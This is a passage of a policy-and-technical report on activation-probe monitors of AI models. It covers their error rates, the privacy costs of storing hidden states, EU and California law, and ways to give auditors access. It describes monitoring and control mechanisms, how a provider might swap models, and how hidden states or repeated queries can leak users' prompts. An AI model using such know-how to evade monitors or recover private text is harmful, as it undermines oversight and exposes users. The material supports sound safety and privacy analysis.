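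| Escalation | The text and a second score | The second model, and reviewers if the provider allows it | Not for the decision itself |
| Outcome | An answer, a refusal or an alert | The monitoring team, and sometimes the customer | To handle appeals and act against an account |

No step requires activations to outlast the request.

### The monitors in use

Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with the same model prompted to judge the text. Their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

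| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. Letting it decide the clear cases and sending the rest to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. The paper's main text gives the share sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. The difference matters for privacy because it changes how many users have their text read by a second model.

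Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. At the rates in the table, the probe alone would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Almost 99% of the flagged requests in its log would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic's monitor is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from all the model's layers, for both prompts and answers. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second model, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At these rates, out of 10 million exchanges, the second model would check about 550,000 and the system would flag 5,000 for refusal.

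The system added 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers did, and it was harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system.

Neither paper appears to state what the live monitor keeps after a request ends. Both discuss storing activations for training, but they give opposite advice.

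### Reasons to keep activations

Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads only one layer. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different starting points and used an automated search to try about 2,500 designs. Saving the activations let them do this on small machines instead of ones large enough to run Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues found it better to recompute activations during training, because their probe reads every layer and moving that much data to and from storage took far longer than running the model again.

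In both cases the developers started from a chosen set of texts, so neither method requires logging every user's activations. Starting from text also lets developers remove personal information before computing activations, as was done for the ordinary user traffic in Google's training data. A provider can replace "Anna Lindqvist" with "a patient" before running the model, but it can't reliably remove the name from saved hidden states, because the states at later positions also depend on it.

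A provider may also want activations to investigate an incident. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, engineers will want to know what the model represented at the time, perhaps by running a probe or verbalizer that didn't exist then. But the weights and tokens determine the hidden states, apart from small rounding differences, so engineers can recompute them later. They can do this only if the provider has kept that version of the model and the complete text, including hidden instructions and tool results.

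Research has the same needs. Fraser-Taliente's team began with transcripts, and could choose which positions to examine afterwards.

The strongest argument for retention is that some misuse shows up only in patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of stolen passwords, where each request can look normal and only the change in behaviour reveals the theft. A monitor that discards its data immediately will miss that change. This is a reason to keep some data for a while, but Anthropic chose to keep prompts and outputs, and its existing rules for access and deletion already covered text.

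If a provider has promised not to keep text, storing hidden states at every position would break that promise in substance, because anyone who has the model's weights could usually recover the exact prompt from those states. The temptation to store activations is also strongest under such a promise, since an engineer might argue that a table of decimals isn't customer content.

### The cost of storage

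A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes

4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes

per token per layer. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so one layer takes up 2,048 times as much space as the text. All 32 layers of a model the size of Llama-3-8B take up 65,536 times as much.

| What the provider keeps | One request of 1,000 tokens | 10 million such requests a day, for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
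| Text | 4 KB | 1.2 TB |
| One vector | 8 KB | 2.5 TB |
| Every position, one layer | 8.2 MB | 2,500 TB |
| Every position, 32 layers | 262 MB | 79,000 TB |

Very long prompts make this worse. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. At the same vector size, a prompt of that length would produce over 7 GB of activations per layer. Training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

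Recomputing the states takes little processor time if the provider needs them for only a few requests. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the processor speed assumed earlier, one processor would take 0.16 seconds for a 1,000-token request. It could regenerate the states for a day's 5,000 refusals in about 13 minutes, and for a sample of 100,000 requests in under five hours. Few teams need the states for all 10 million requests, but regenerating them would take more than 18 days, so a team that needed them repeatedly would have a reason to store them.

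### Five ways to keep less than everything

The risk a log poses also depends on who obtains it. An employee may have the model's weights and the tools to read activations, while an outsider who copies a database may have neither.

| What the log contains | Employee with the weights | Intruder with only the log |
|---|---|---|
| One final score per request | Could roughly check a guess at the text | Which requests scored high, and perhaps for what |
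| Selected features | Topics, and rough copies of activations | Topics, if the log includes the labels |
| One vector per request | The gist and some personal traits, or the exact text if most of it is predictable | Little, unless they also have matching texts or a related model |
| Every position at one layer | Nearly always the whole prompt | Little at first, but the whole prompt if the weights leak |
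| Verbalizer output | Themes, traits and some quotations, mixed with false claims | The same, in plain English |

For the clinic, a single score would show that someone there asked something suspicious. A verbalizer's description might include "patient with lupus", which anyone who could open the log could find with a word search. The states at every position contain more of the database, including other patients' names, but a thief who can't decode them can't use them. Descriptions are therefore the main concern for a provider that expects outside thieves, while full sets of states matter more if it expects dishonest staff.

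Storing encrypted text protects user data better than storing activations, even though activations are hard to decode. Encrypted text also takes up far less space, and the provider can make it unreadable later by destroying the key.

A provider that logs the "score only" might store just the final score, or it might store the score at each token so that engineers can see which passage set off the probe. With per-token scores, someone who also had the weights and the probe could search for the prompt one token at a time. If 16-bit scores were spread evenly, each would leave about two candidates from a vocabulary of 128,000, and a language model could often tell which one made sense. Real scores cluster, which makes the search harder, and nobody seems to have tried it. A provider could easily store only the highest score instead.

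### What providers' promises cover

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that use its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention, even if they previously had zero data retention. Its stated reason, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is to detect misuse across several requests. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter.

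Many companies objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to use the models. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems still analyze a rolling window of traffic, but flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

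Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, which includes the models released in November 2026, still sets a default minimum retention of 30 days, so the headline of Willing's article overstates the change. Eligible businesses can have zero retention for their internal applications while the new system rolls out, but real-time safety classifiers still check all their traffic.

OpenAI took a similar approach in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related requests, with the content either on the customer's own systems or encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, except that it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. The announcement gives no time limit for keeping the alerts.

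These promises are about prompts and responses, and neither company's announcement mentions activations. Willing advises businesses to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals. Businesses should also ask whether it covers hidden states and verbalizer output.

Without zero retention, data derived from a conversation can be kept longer than its text. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as breaking its rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to its business products. A mistaken score could therefore remain on record for five years after the conversation that would disprove it is deleted. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these scores include those from probes.

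OpenAI says its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them. IntuitionLabs, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that this metadata includes classifier outputs and that the logs are usually kept for up to 30 days.

Deletion requests raise a similar problem. When a business user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from the history immediately and from its storage within 30 days. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it to train future models. Neither rule clearly covers a probe already trained on the conversation, or a researcher's description of the activations it produced. To delete derived data reliably, a provider has to label each vector, score and description with the conversation it came from, and set it to expire no later than that conversation. These labels make the data easier to link to a person, but the provider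 needs them to find what to delete.

A company can also limit whose activations it studies by asking for consent. In their autoencoder study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their random sample of user conversations only from people who had opted in to training. They also used conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's rules, but don't mention an opt-in for those. Someone who agrees to help train a chatbot may not expect researchers to generate written descriptions of what the model inferred about them, so a separate opt-in for this kind of research would be clearer.

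### Fewer readers, more inspection

The privacy argument for probes is that they can replace human reviewers. A provider could have staff read samples of conversations to find dangerous requests, but most of what they read would be private and harmless. A probe processes every conversation but outputs only a number, and in Anthropic's test even the second model received only about one exchange in 18. Tetali, who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, makes a related case in *Improving Safety with Privacy* for using encryption and secure hardware so that strong safety checks don't require routine human access. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals. If no employee can see the text, the user may have to disclose it to prove that a flag was wrong.

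This argument holds only if the probe reduces how much staff read. If staff reviewed every flag from a probe like Google's, with no second model screening the flags first, they would read about 7,000 innocent requests per million. A provider that had never reviewed conversations would then have reduced its users' privacy.

The opposing argument is that probes make it normal to inspect every request, which the computation required used to limit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small language model reading the text. Running 100 probes would therefore take less than 0.5% as many operations as the small model. Each published system detects one kind of serious misuse, but the same software could load weights for detecting illness, political views or plans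 to join a union, and users would notice no difference.

Neither paper gives any sign that this has happened, but users have no way to check. A provider could limit the harm from a log by keeping only final scores and deleting those of requests that the monitor lets through, but this would not limit how many things the provider looks for. Remote attestation could help with that if the approved program included a published list of its probes, because adding a probe would then change the program's hash.

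## The legal status of stored activations

In the European Union, a company's duties over stored activations depend mainly on whether the activations count as personal data. If they do, the company needs a legal ground for keeping them, and the people they concern can ask to see them or have them deleted. As of December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether hidden states are personal data, so the best available answer comes from the general definition of personal data and from cases about other kinds of data.

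### The test for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The format doesn't matter, so a table of numbers can qualify. Under Recital 26, in the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if the company holding the data or someone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a method doesn't meet this test if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort.

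Recovering a text does not necessarily identify a person. The prompt "Write a poem about autumn" identifies nobody, so if a company keeps it with no link to an account, neither the prompt nor its activations would usually be personal data. The prompt "Anna Lindqvist has lupus" can identify her even without a link to an account. It also contains health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process unless a specific exception applies.

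### EDPS v SRB

The most relevant judgment arose from the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes, a form of pseudonymization, and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them. A lower court annulled that decision, and in September 2025 the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside.

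The comments expressed personal opinions and therefore related to their authors, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). But pseudonymized data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", a phrase quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether the data is personal for a recipient such as Deloitte depends on whether that recipient could realistically identify the commenters. However, the Court assessed the SRB's duty to name recipients from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could identify no one.

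The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymization exactly as the GDPR does.

Deloitte could read the comments it received but didn't have the information linking them to their authors. By the same reasoning, someone who recovers only a name and a disease from a prompt holds personal data, while someone who recovers every word of a prompt may not if they can't link it to a person.

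### Three holders of the same activations

Suppose a clinic sends "Anna Lindqvist has lupus" to a chatbot and the provider stores activations from the message. The table gives the most likely result under the GDPR's test for three possible holders of those activations. No court has decided any of these cases.

| Holder | Hidden states at every position | Last hidden state only | A probe's yes or no |
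|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with the text and the weights | Personal data | Personal data | Personal data if linked to the prompt or to Anna |
| Contractor with the weights only | Almost certainly personal data | Depends on how predictable the wording is | Probably not |
| Recipient with neither | Probably not, while the model stays private | Probably not, while the model stays private | Probably not |

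Deleting the text but keeping the full set of states hardly changes the provider's legal position. At the speed Thomas and colleagues reported, a search would recover a ten-token sentence in less than half a minute, which is far from disproportionate effort. The provider might have an internal rule against such a search, but *Breyer* dealt with methods that the law prohibits. It is undecided whether a company's own rule, which it can change at any time, would have the same effect.

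The contractor might be an interpretability firm that receives hidden states from an open model, with the account names removed. Removing the names gives less protection than it did in the SRB case, because Anna's name is in the prompt, which the firm can recover. The firm can't tell in advance which of a million prompts contain a name, so in practice it would have to treat the whole collection as personal data. A contract could forbid inversion, but no court has decided whether such a ban makes inversion a means not reasonably likely to be used. If the firm had only the last state, it usually couldn't recover Anna's name unless most of the wording was predictable.

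A recipient with neither, such as a storage company that holds states from a private model, probably doesn't hold personal data as long as it has no matching texts and can't query the model. That could change if the weights became public, even if the files stayed the same, because anyone could then search the states. If the model is already open, the storage company can download the weights and is in the contractor's position. Either way, under *EDPS v SRB*, a provider that is responsible for the data and plans to use such a company should tell users so when it collects their prompts.

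The Court has also said that data which is not personal in itself can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who can identify the people concerned. If researchers publish hidden states that an open model produced from real users' prompts, anyone can download both the states and the weights, so the researchers can't treat the states as non-personal just because they never decoded them.

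### Whether hidden states need the same protection as prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that any system that stores, caches or transmits them is effectively handling the user's exact text and should have the same obligations as if it held the prompt. This is right for a provider that has the model's weights and the states at every position, as long as the states carry no obligations beyond those that apply to the prompt. For example, the states computed from a request for a poem about autumn are no more personal than the request itself.

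The argument goes too far when applied to other holders. Injectivity means that the states determine the prompt, but the GDPR's test is about who could realistically identify a person from them. An encrypted file also determines its text, but someone without the key can't read it. A storage company that has neither the model nor matching texts is in much the same position.

In another respect, the argument is too strict. It requires exact recovery, but a person can be identifiable from an imperfect reconstruction. Morris and colleagues' reconstructions of hospital notes usually kept the full name even when other words were wrong. Sentence embeddings can therefore be personal data for anyone able to run such an attack, even though the proof about exact recovery from decoder-only models doesn't apply to most of these embeddings.

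Nikolaou and colleagues cite a July 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner as an example of regulators falling behind. The commissioner concluded that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations, and that storing a model therefore does not count as processing personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion concerns training data in the weights, not hidden states computed from a user's prompt.

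A hidden state comes from one prompt, whereas weights combine faint traces of an enormous number of texts. The Hamburg paper also accepted that people have rights over the inputs and outputs of an AI system, and a full set of hidden states is much closer to an input than to a set of weights. The paper therefore gives a company little support for calling an activation log anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious about weights in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Authorities have to assess this case by case, taking into account all means reasonably likely to be used, and can consider how well the model resists attacks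 such as membership inference and inversion.

The Opinion doesn't address activations computed from users' prompts. If an authority applied the same standard to a log of them, a company would have to show that attacks on the log fail, not just that the log contains only numbers. A log of yes-or-no results with no account names might meet the standard, but a full set of hidden states almost certainly wouldn't if the company had the model's weights.

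Regulators already treat some vectors from neural networks as personal data. Face-recognition systems convert a photograph into a vector and compare it with others. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of face photographs and the biometric codes computed from them. The comparison with hidden states is limited, because Clearview computed its codes to recognize people, while a hidden state identifies someone only if the prompt or the records stored with it do.

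### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-based test to Article 4(1) as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under this test, information would not be personal data for an organization that couldn't identify the person, even if another organization could. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission help define when pseudonymized data stops being personal for certain organizations.

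The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, has rejected the change to the definition. Its April working document, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that a majority of delegations wanted both provisions removed. The document proposed replacing them with an Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the law's main text. The Board would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymization effectively prevents anyone but the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use the data) from identifying people. That opinion would not directly bind companies or national authorities.

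The recipient-based approach then partly returned. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that a draft of 3 September would treat pseudonymized data as not personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual, while leaving the general definition of personal data unchanged. The position the governments agreed on 21 October keeps that definition and adds wording on pseudonymization and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

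None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate only after that. The existing Article 4(1) applies until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

The new wording would make little difference to a provider that has the weights, because the provider can identify people itself. It could matter more to the storage company, but it is unclear whether hidden states count as pseudonymized data. Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymized only if nobody can link it to a person without additional information, which the organization must keep separately and protect. A model's weights might be such information if they are private, but not if anyone can download them.

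The Council's position also includes an article that would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of asking for consent, when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Rudl adds that people would keep a right to object. A provider could cite legitimate interest to justify training a probe on users' activations. Health data would still need its own exception. The April draft limited the proposed exception to sensitive data that a company processes incidentally, which would exclude a probe built to detect illness.

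### California's broader wording

California's AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Its examples are compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

The list doesn't mention activations, but it is not exhaustive. A full set of hidden states resembles a compressed file in that the right software can restore the text from it. The information must still identify, relate to or describe a particular consumer or household, or be reasonably capable of being linked to one. A company can therefore no longer argue that vectors are exempt merely because they are numbers, but it can still argue that they can't reasonably be linked to anyone.

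California's law exempts deidentified information only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer, the company publicly commits not to reidentify it, and the company binds recipients by contract. Hidden states from a prompt containing a name would probably fail the first condition if held by anyone with the model's weights. No published decision seems to have applied AB 1008 to activations.

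### What the company would have to do

Under the GDPR, a person can ask for a copy of their data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must be faithful and intelligible. Raw activations, at 4,096 decimals per token, would not be intelligible to most users. A useful response would contain the readable prompt and any scores or descriptions derived from the activations. In 2017, the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By analogy, a verbalizer's statement that "the user is a woman with lupus" would be personal data even if it were false, and the user could ask for a correction.

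Access is harder if the provider has deleted both the text and the account name. The GDPR doesn't require a company to obtain extra information just to identify someone, but users can supply it themselves. A user who still has the exact prompt could send it to the provider, which could run it through the model and look for matching vectors. Nobody has decided whether a provider would have to do this, or whether it would have to invert stored states to answer a request.

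A request for deletion would have to cover logged activations and caches as well as text, since the provider could otherwise recover the deleted text from them. It is less clear whether the request would also cover probes trained on the activations. The closest guidance is the Board's test for models, which suggests that a provider could keep a probe if nobody could realistically extract anyone's data from it, but no authority has confirmed this for probes. Nor has any authority said whether destroying a private model's weights would count as deleting the states it produced. Deleting the states themselves is safer, because decoders trained on related models sometimes work on them.

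If someone steals activations that count as personal data, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high, unless protections such as encryption made the data unintelligible to the thief. A company whose model is private might argue that hidden states are unintelligible without the weights, but a company whose model is open cannot, because the thief can download them. Even for a private model, the argument is weaker than it would be for encrypted data, because the company keeps using the weights and may later leak or publish them. Whether hidden states without the weights count as protected is also an open question in California, where consumers can sue over some breaches of unencrypted data, such as a name stored with medical information.

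The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would require companies to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, and to do so within 96 hours. If it became law, whether a company reported a theft of vectors would often depend on how easily it thought the thief could decode them.

The GDPR also requires companies to process only the data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. Engineers can usually recompute hidden states from selected conversations, so a provider would struggle to justify storing them for every user. It might more easily justify storing a small sample that it uses repeatedly and deletes no later than the prompts.

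## Giving outside auditors access to internals without exposing users

Safety auditors have a better reason than most outsiders to look at activations, but they ask for much the same access that an attacker needs to recover prompts. The privacy risk is greatest when an audit covers real users' conversations, which many audits don't need.

### Why answers may not be enough

An auditor who can only submit prompts and read the answers has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more access. With the weights, activations and gradients as well, they can run stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The paper also argues that auditors should see training methods, code, deployment details and the company's own test results, which help them choose what to test.

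A model that refuses to help make a toxin may refuse everyone, or it may have refused because it recognized the request as a test. The answer looks the same either way, but a probe that detects when the model represents its situation as a test could give the auditor some evidence of which explanation is right.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It notes that the same black-box tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves. A probe score or a verbalizer's description needs interpretation and can be wrong, so internals are best used alongside black-box tests.

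Outside access has grown quickly since then. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

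### Which questions need real users' prompts

| Audit question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent a test as a test? | Prompts the auditor writes |
| Does a probe catch known kinds of attack? | Prompts from the auditor or paid testers |
| Can a tool infer users' age or native language? | Public writing, or conversations from people who consent |
| Does the monitor check all the traffic it should? | Records of which requests it checked, without text or activations |
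| How often does a probe flag innocent people? | Real traffic |
| Does the model behave differently in ordinary use? | Real traffic |

False alarms need real traffic because the rate depends on what people ask. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. If 5% of harmless requests are about security, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 6.7% = 1.0%

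and if 20% are, it is 1.9%. An auditor could measure both rates on invented prompts and still not know the mix. Real users also phrase things in ways an auditor wouldn't think of.

Consent only partly solves this problem. Law firms and clinics are unlikely to opt in, so a sample of volunteers could miss the false alarms that matter most to these organizations. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to use sensitive data securely in evaluations, because evaluators increasingly want tests that predict how a system will behave in real use.

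### An auditor who keeps a copy

Dong and colleagues warn about a dishonest auditor that stores copies of the activations and later inverts them to recover user data. The company would not notice, because the auditor does this on its own computers and never contacts a user or tampers with the model.

A dishonest auditor who lacks the weights needs a collection of texts and their hidden states to train a decoder that recovers users' prompts. An honest auditor needs the same kind of collection to train a probe for a particular layer, so the company can't tell from the requests whether an auditor is honest. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights as well, but a dishonest auditor could then search for the prompts token by token without a decoder.

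Even an honest auditor could expose users. Researchers often keep their data so that others can check their results, and a thief could copy those files.

Auditors should not have both the model's weights and full hidden states from real users on a machine they control. Most audits don't need that combination. Auditors can instead have every activation for prompts that contain no user data, and only a few summary statistics for real traffic.

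### Five ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the developer could hide | What a user risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts only | Answers and activations for its own prompts | Problems that appear only in real use | Nothing |
| Auditor's code runs at the developer | Totals the developer releases | Data it left out, or results it changed | Little from a few totals, more from many |
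| Enclave both sides trust | Approved results and proof of which program ran | Data it never put into the enclave | The same, plus attacks on the hardware |
| Redacted samples | Some texts, perhaps with activations | The samples it didn't choose | Details the redaction missed |
| On-site review under confidentiality | Possibly raw text and internal tools | Anything outside the reviewers' access | A stranger reads the conversation |

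If the auditor uses test prompts, the developer might also provide a better-behaved model than the one the public gets. Activation fingerprints, described below, can help detect this.

When the auditor's code runs on the developer's systems, someone has to read it first, because a program that is supposed to return an average could hide user text in the digits. A 64-bit number can hold eight characters, enough for a diagnosis such as "lupus". The developer should therefore round the results as well as check the code.

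Redaction has to happen before the model computes the activations, but redaction changes the input, so the probe may give a different score from the one it gave in live use. For example, if a deleted name helped cause a false alarm, the auditor may not see that false alarm.

On-site review gives the auditor the most freedom to follow up on something odd, but it is hard to scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that existing arrangements usually require long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions researchers may ask. Other researchers also can't easily repeat the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

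### What the enclave pilots tested

OpenMined has run two pilots of the enclave arrangement. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Each organization put its confidential material on its own server, along with an invented substitute in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the substitutes. Both organizations then read and signed the code, the real material went into an enclave over an encrypted connection, and the enclave shut down after delivering the result.

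The pilot used public stand-ins for the confidential material, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. It mainly tested whether two organizations could agree on a computation. They did so in 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, and only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the data and running the code.

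At nearly 27 minutes of discussion per program, 100 programs would take about 45 hours to approve. Approving programs this way would suit a fixed benchmark better than interpretability research, where researchers often choose their next question based on the last result. The external researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but might not be for a commercial model. Trask and colleagues suggest that NNsight, software for writing experiments on a model's internals, could help with this.

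The 2026 pilot used material that was actually confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit AVERI tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model on Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

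Both pilots protected an evaluator's test questions and a company's model. Neither used conversations from users, and the announcements of the 2026 pilot don't mention activations. An enclave could run a probe on real traffic in the same way, but then the most sensitive material would belong to users, who had no part in approving the code. Someone would have to check the code on the users' behalf, and the company and the auditor both have other interests.

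### Measuring false alarms without reading messages

Here is how an auditor could measure a hacking probe's false-alarm rate on real traffic. The figures are our own, apart from the probe's 0.7% error rate. The auditor submits one query:

*Choose 100,000 of last month's users at random and one exchange from each. How many of these exchanges did the probe flag?*

Because the sample takes one exchange per user, no person can change the count by more than 1. The result therefore describes a typical user, and heavy users may have a different rate. Nobody needs to read the flagged exchanges to find out which were innocent. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the sample contains about ten attacks, so nearly all of the roughly 700 flags are false alarms.

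An approved program adds Laplace noise before releasing the count. With ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 1/0.1 = 10. Suppose the program releases 712, a rate of 0.71%. The typical errors, measured in exchanges, are

sampling: √(100,000 × 0.007 × 0.993) ≈ 26.4

noise: √2 × 10 ≈ 14.1

both together: √(26.4² + 14.1²) ≈ 29.9

A typical error of 29.9 exchanges is 0.03 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.65% and 0.77%. Without noise, the typical error would be 0.026 points, so protecting privacy adds very little error.

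The noise distorts results far more for small groups. If the auditor asks about 500 users who write in a rare language, the noise alone typically shifts the result by 2.8 percentage points, four times the rate the auditor is trying to measure. Testing whether a monitor treats minorities fairly therefore requires larger samples or weaker privacy.

Repeated queries weaken the protection. Suppose a dishonest auditor knows the result for every sampled exchange except the one from Anna's clinic, and thinks the probe was equally likely to have flagged that one or not. The auditor repeatedly asks for the same count, with fresh noise each time, and averages the answers.

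| Answers received | Total ε | Most that any method could achieve | Accuracy from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 87% |

After 100 answers, the guarantee is almost meaningless, although simply averaging them is still a weak attack. Better statistical methods would need fewer answers. The program can return its stored answer to a repeated question, but the auditor could get around this by excluding a different unrelated person from the count each time.

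A firmer solution is to limit the total ε for all queries about the same data. With a limit of 1, the auditor gets ten numbers at the noise level above, or twenty with twice the noise. For the main query, doubling the noise raises the typical error only from 0.03 to 0.039 percentage points. The limit has to cover all auditors together, because they could pool their answers.

None of this stops the developer from supplying an unusually harmless month of traffic. The developer could publish a hash of the whole log before the auditor picks the random sample, so that any later change to the log would be detectable. The auditor could also send some requests from ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the log.

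### Checking which model ran

An audit is of little use if the company then serves a different model. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check that the company is serving the approved model. The provider computes a small fingerprint of the activations while the model answers, and a verifier later runs the same text through the approved model and checks its activations against the fingerprint.

Suppose a hidden state is (0.6, 0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and the fingerprint keeps its two largest numbers. These are 0.6 at position 1 and 0.8 at position 2. The line through these two points is

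y = 0.4 + 0.2x

so the provider stores only 0.4 and 0.2. The verifier recomputes the state, finds its largest numbers at positions 1 and 2, and sees that the line gives the right values there. If a different model had produced the state (0.1, −0.2, 0.9, 0.7), its largest numbers would be at positions 3 and 4. The line gives 1.0 and 1.2 there instead of 0.9 and 0.7, so the check fails.

*TOPLOC* does this with the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens and a polynomial with 128 coefficients. At 2 bytes per coefficient, this takes about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for a full state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The check also tolerates the small differences between graphics processors.

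Nobody seems to have published a test of how much text an attacker could recover from these fingerprints. They could hold enough information to leak text, since 8 bytes is 64 bits and identifying a token takes at most about 17. Anyone with the weights can use a fingerprint to confirm a guess at the text, because verification works the same way, so fingerprints of real conversations need protection too.

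The privacy problem with ordinary verification is more obvious, because the verifier needs the text. An auditor can avoid this by checking only its own prompts, but a dishonest provider might recognize those prompts and use the approved model only for them.

Private inference could help here. If the provider can't read the requests or tell who sent them, it can't single out the tests. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, chosen at random. The chance that 300 test prompts all miss the substitution is

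0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

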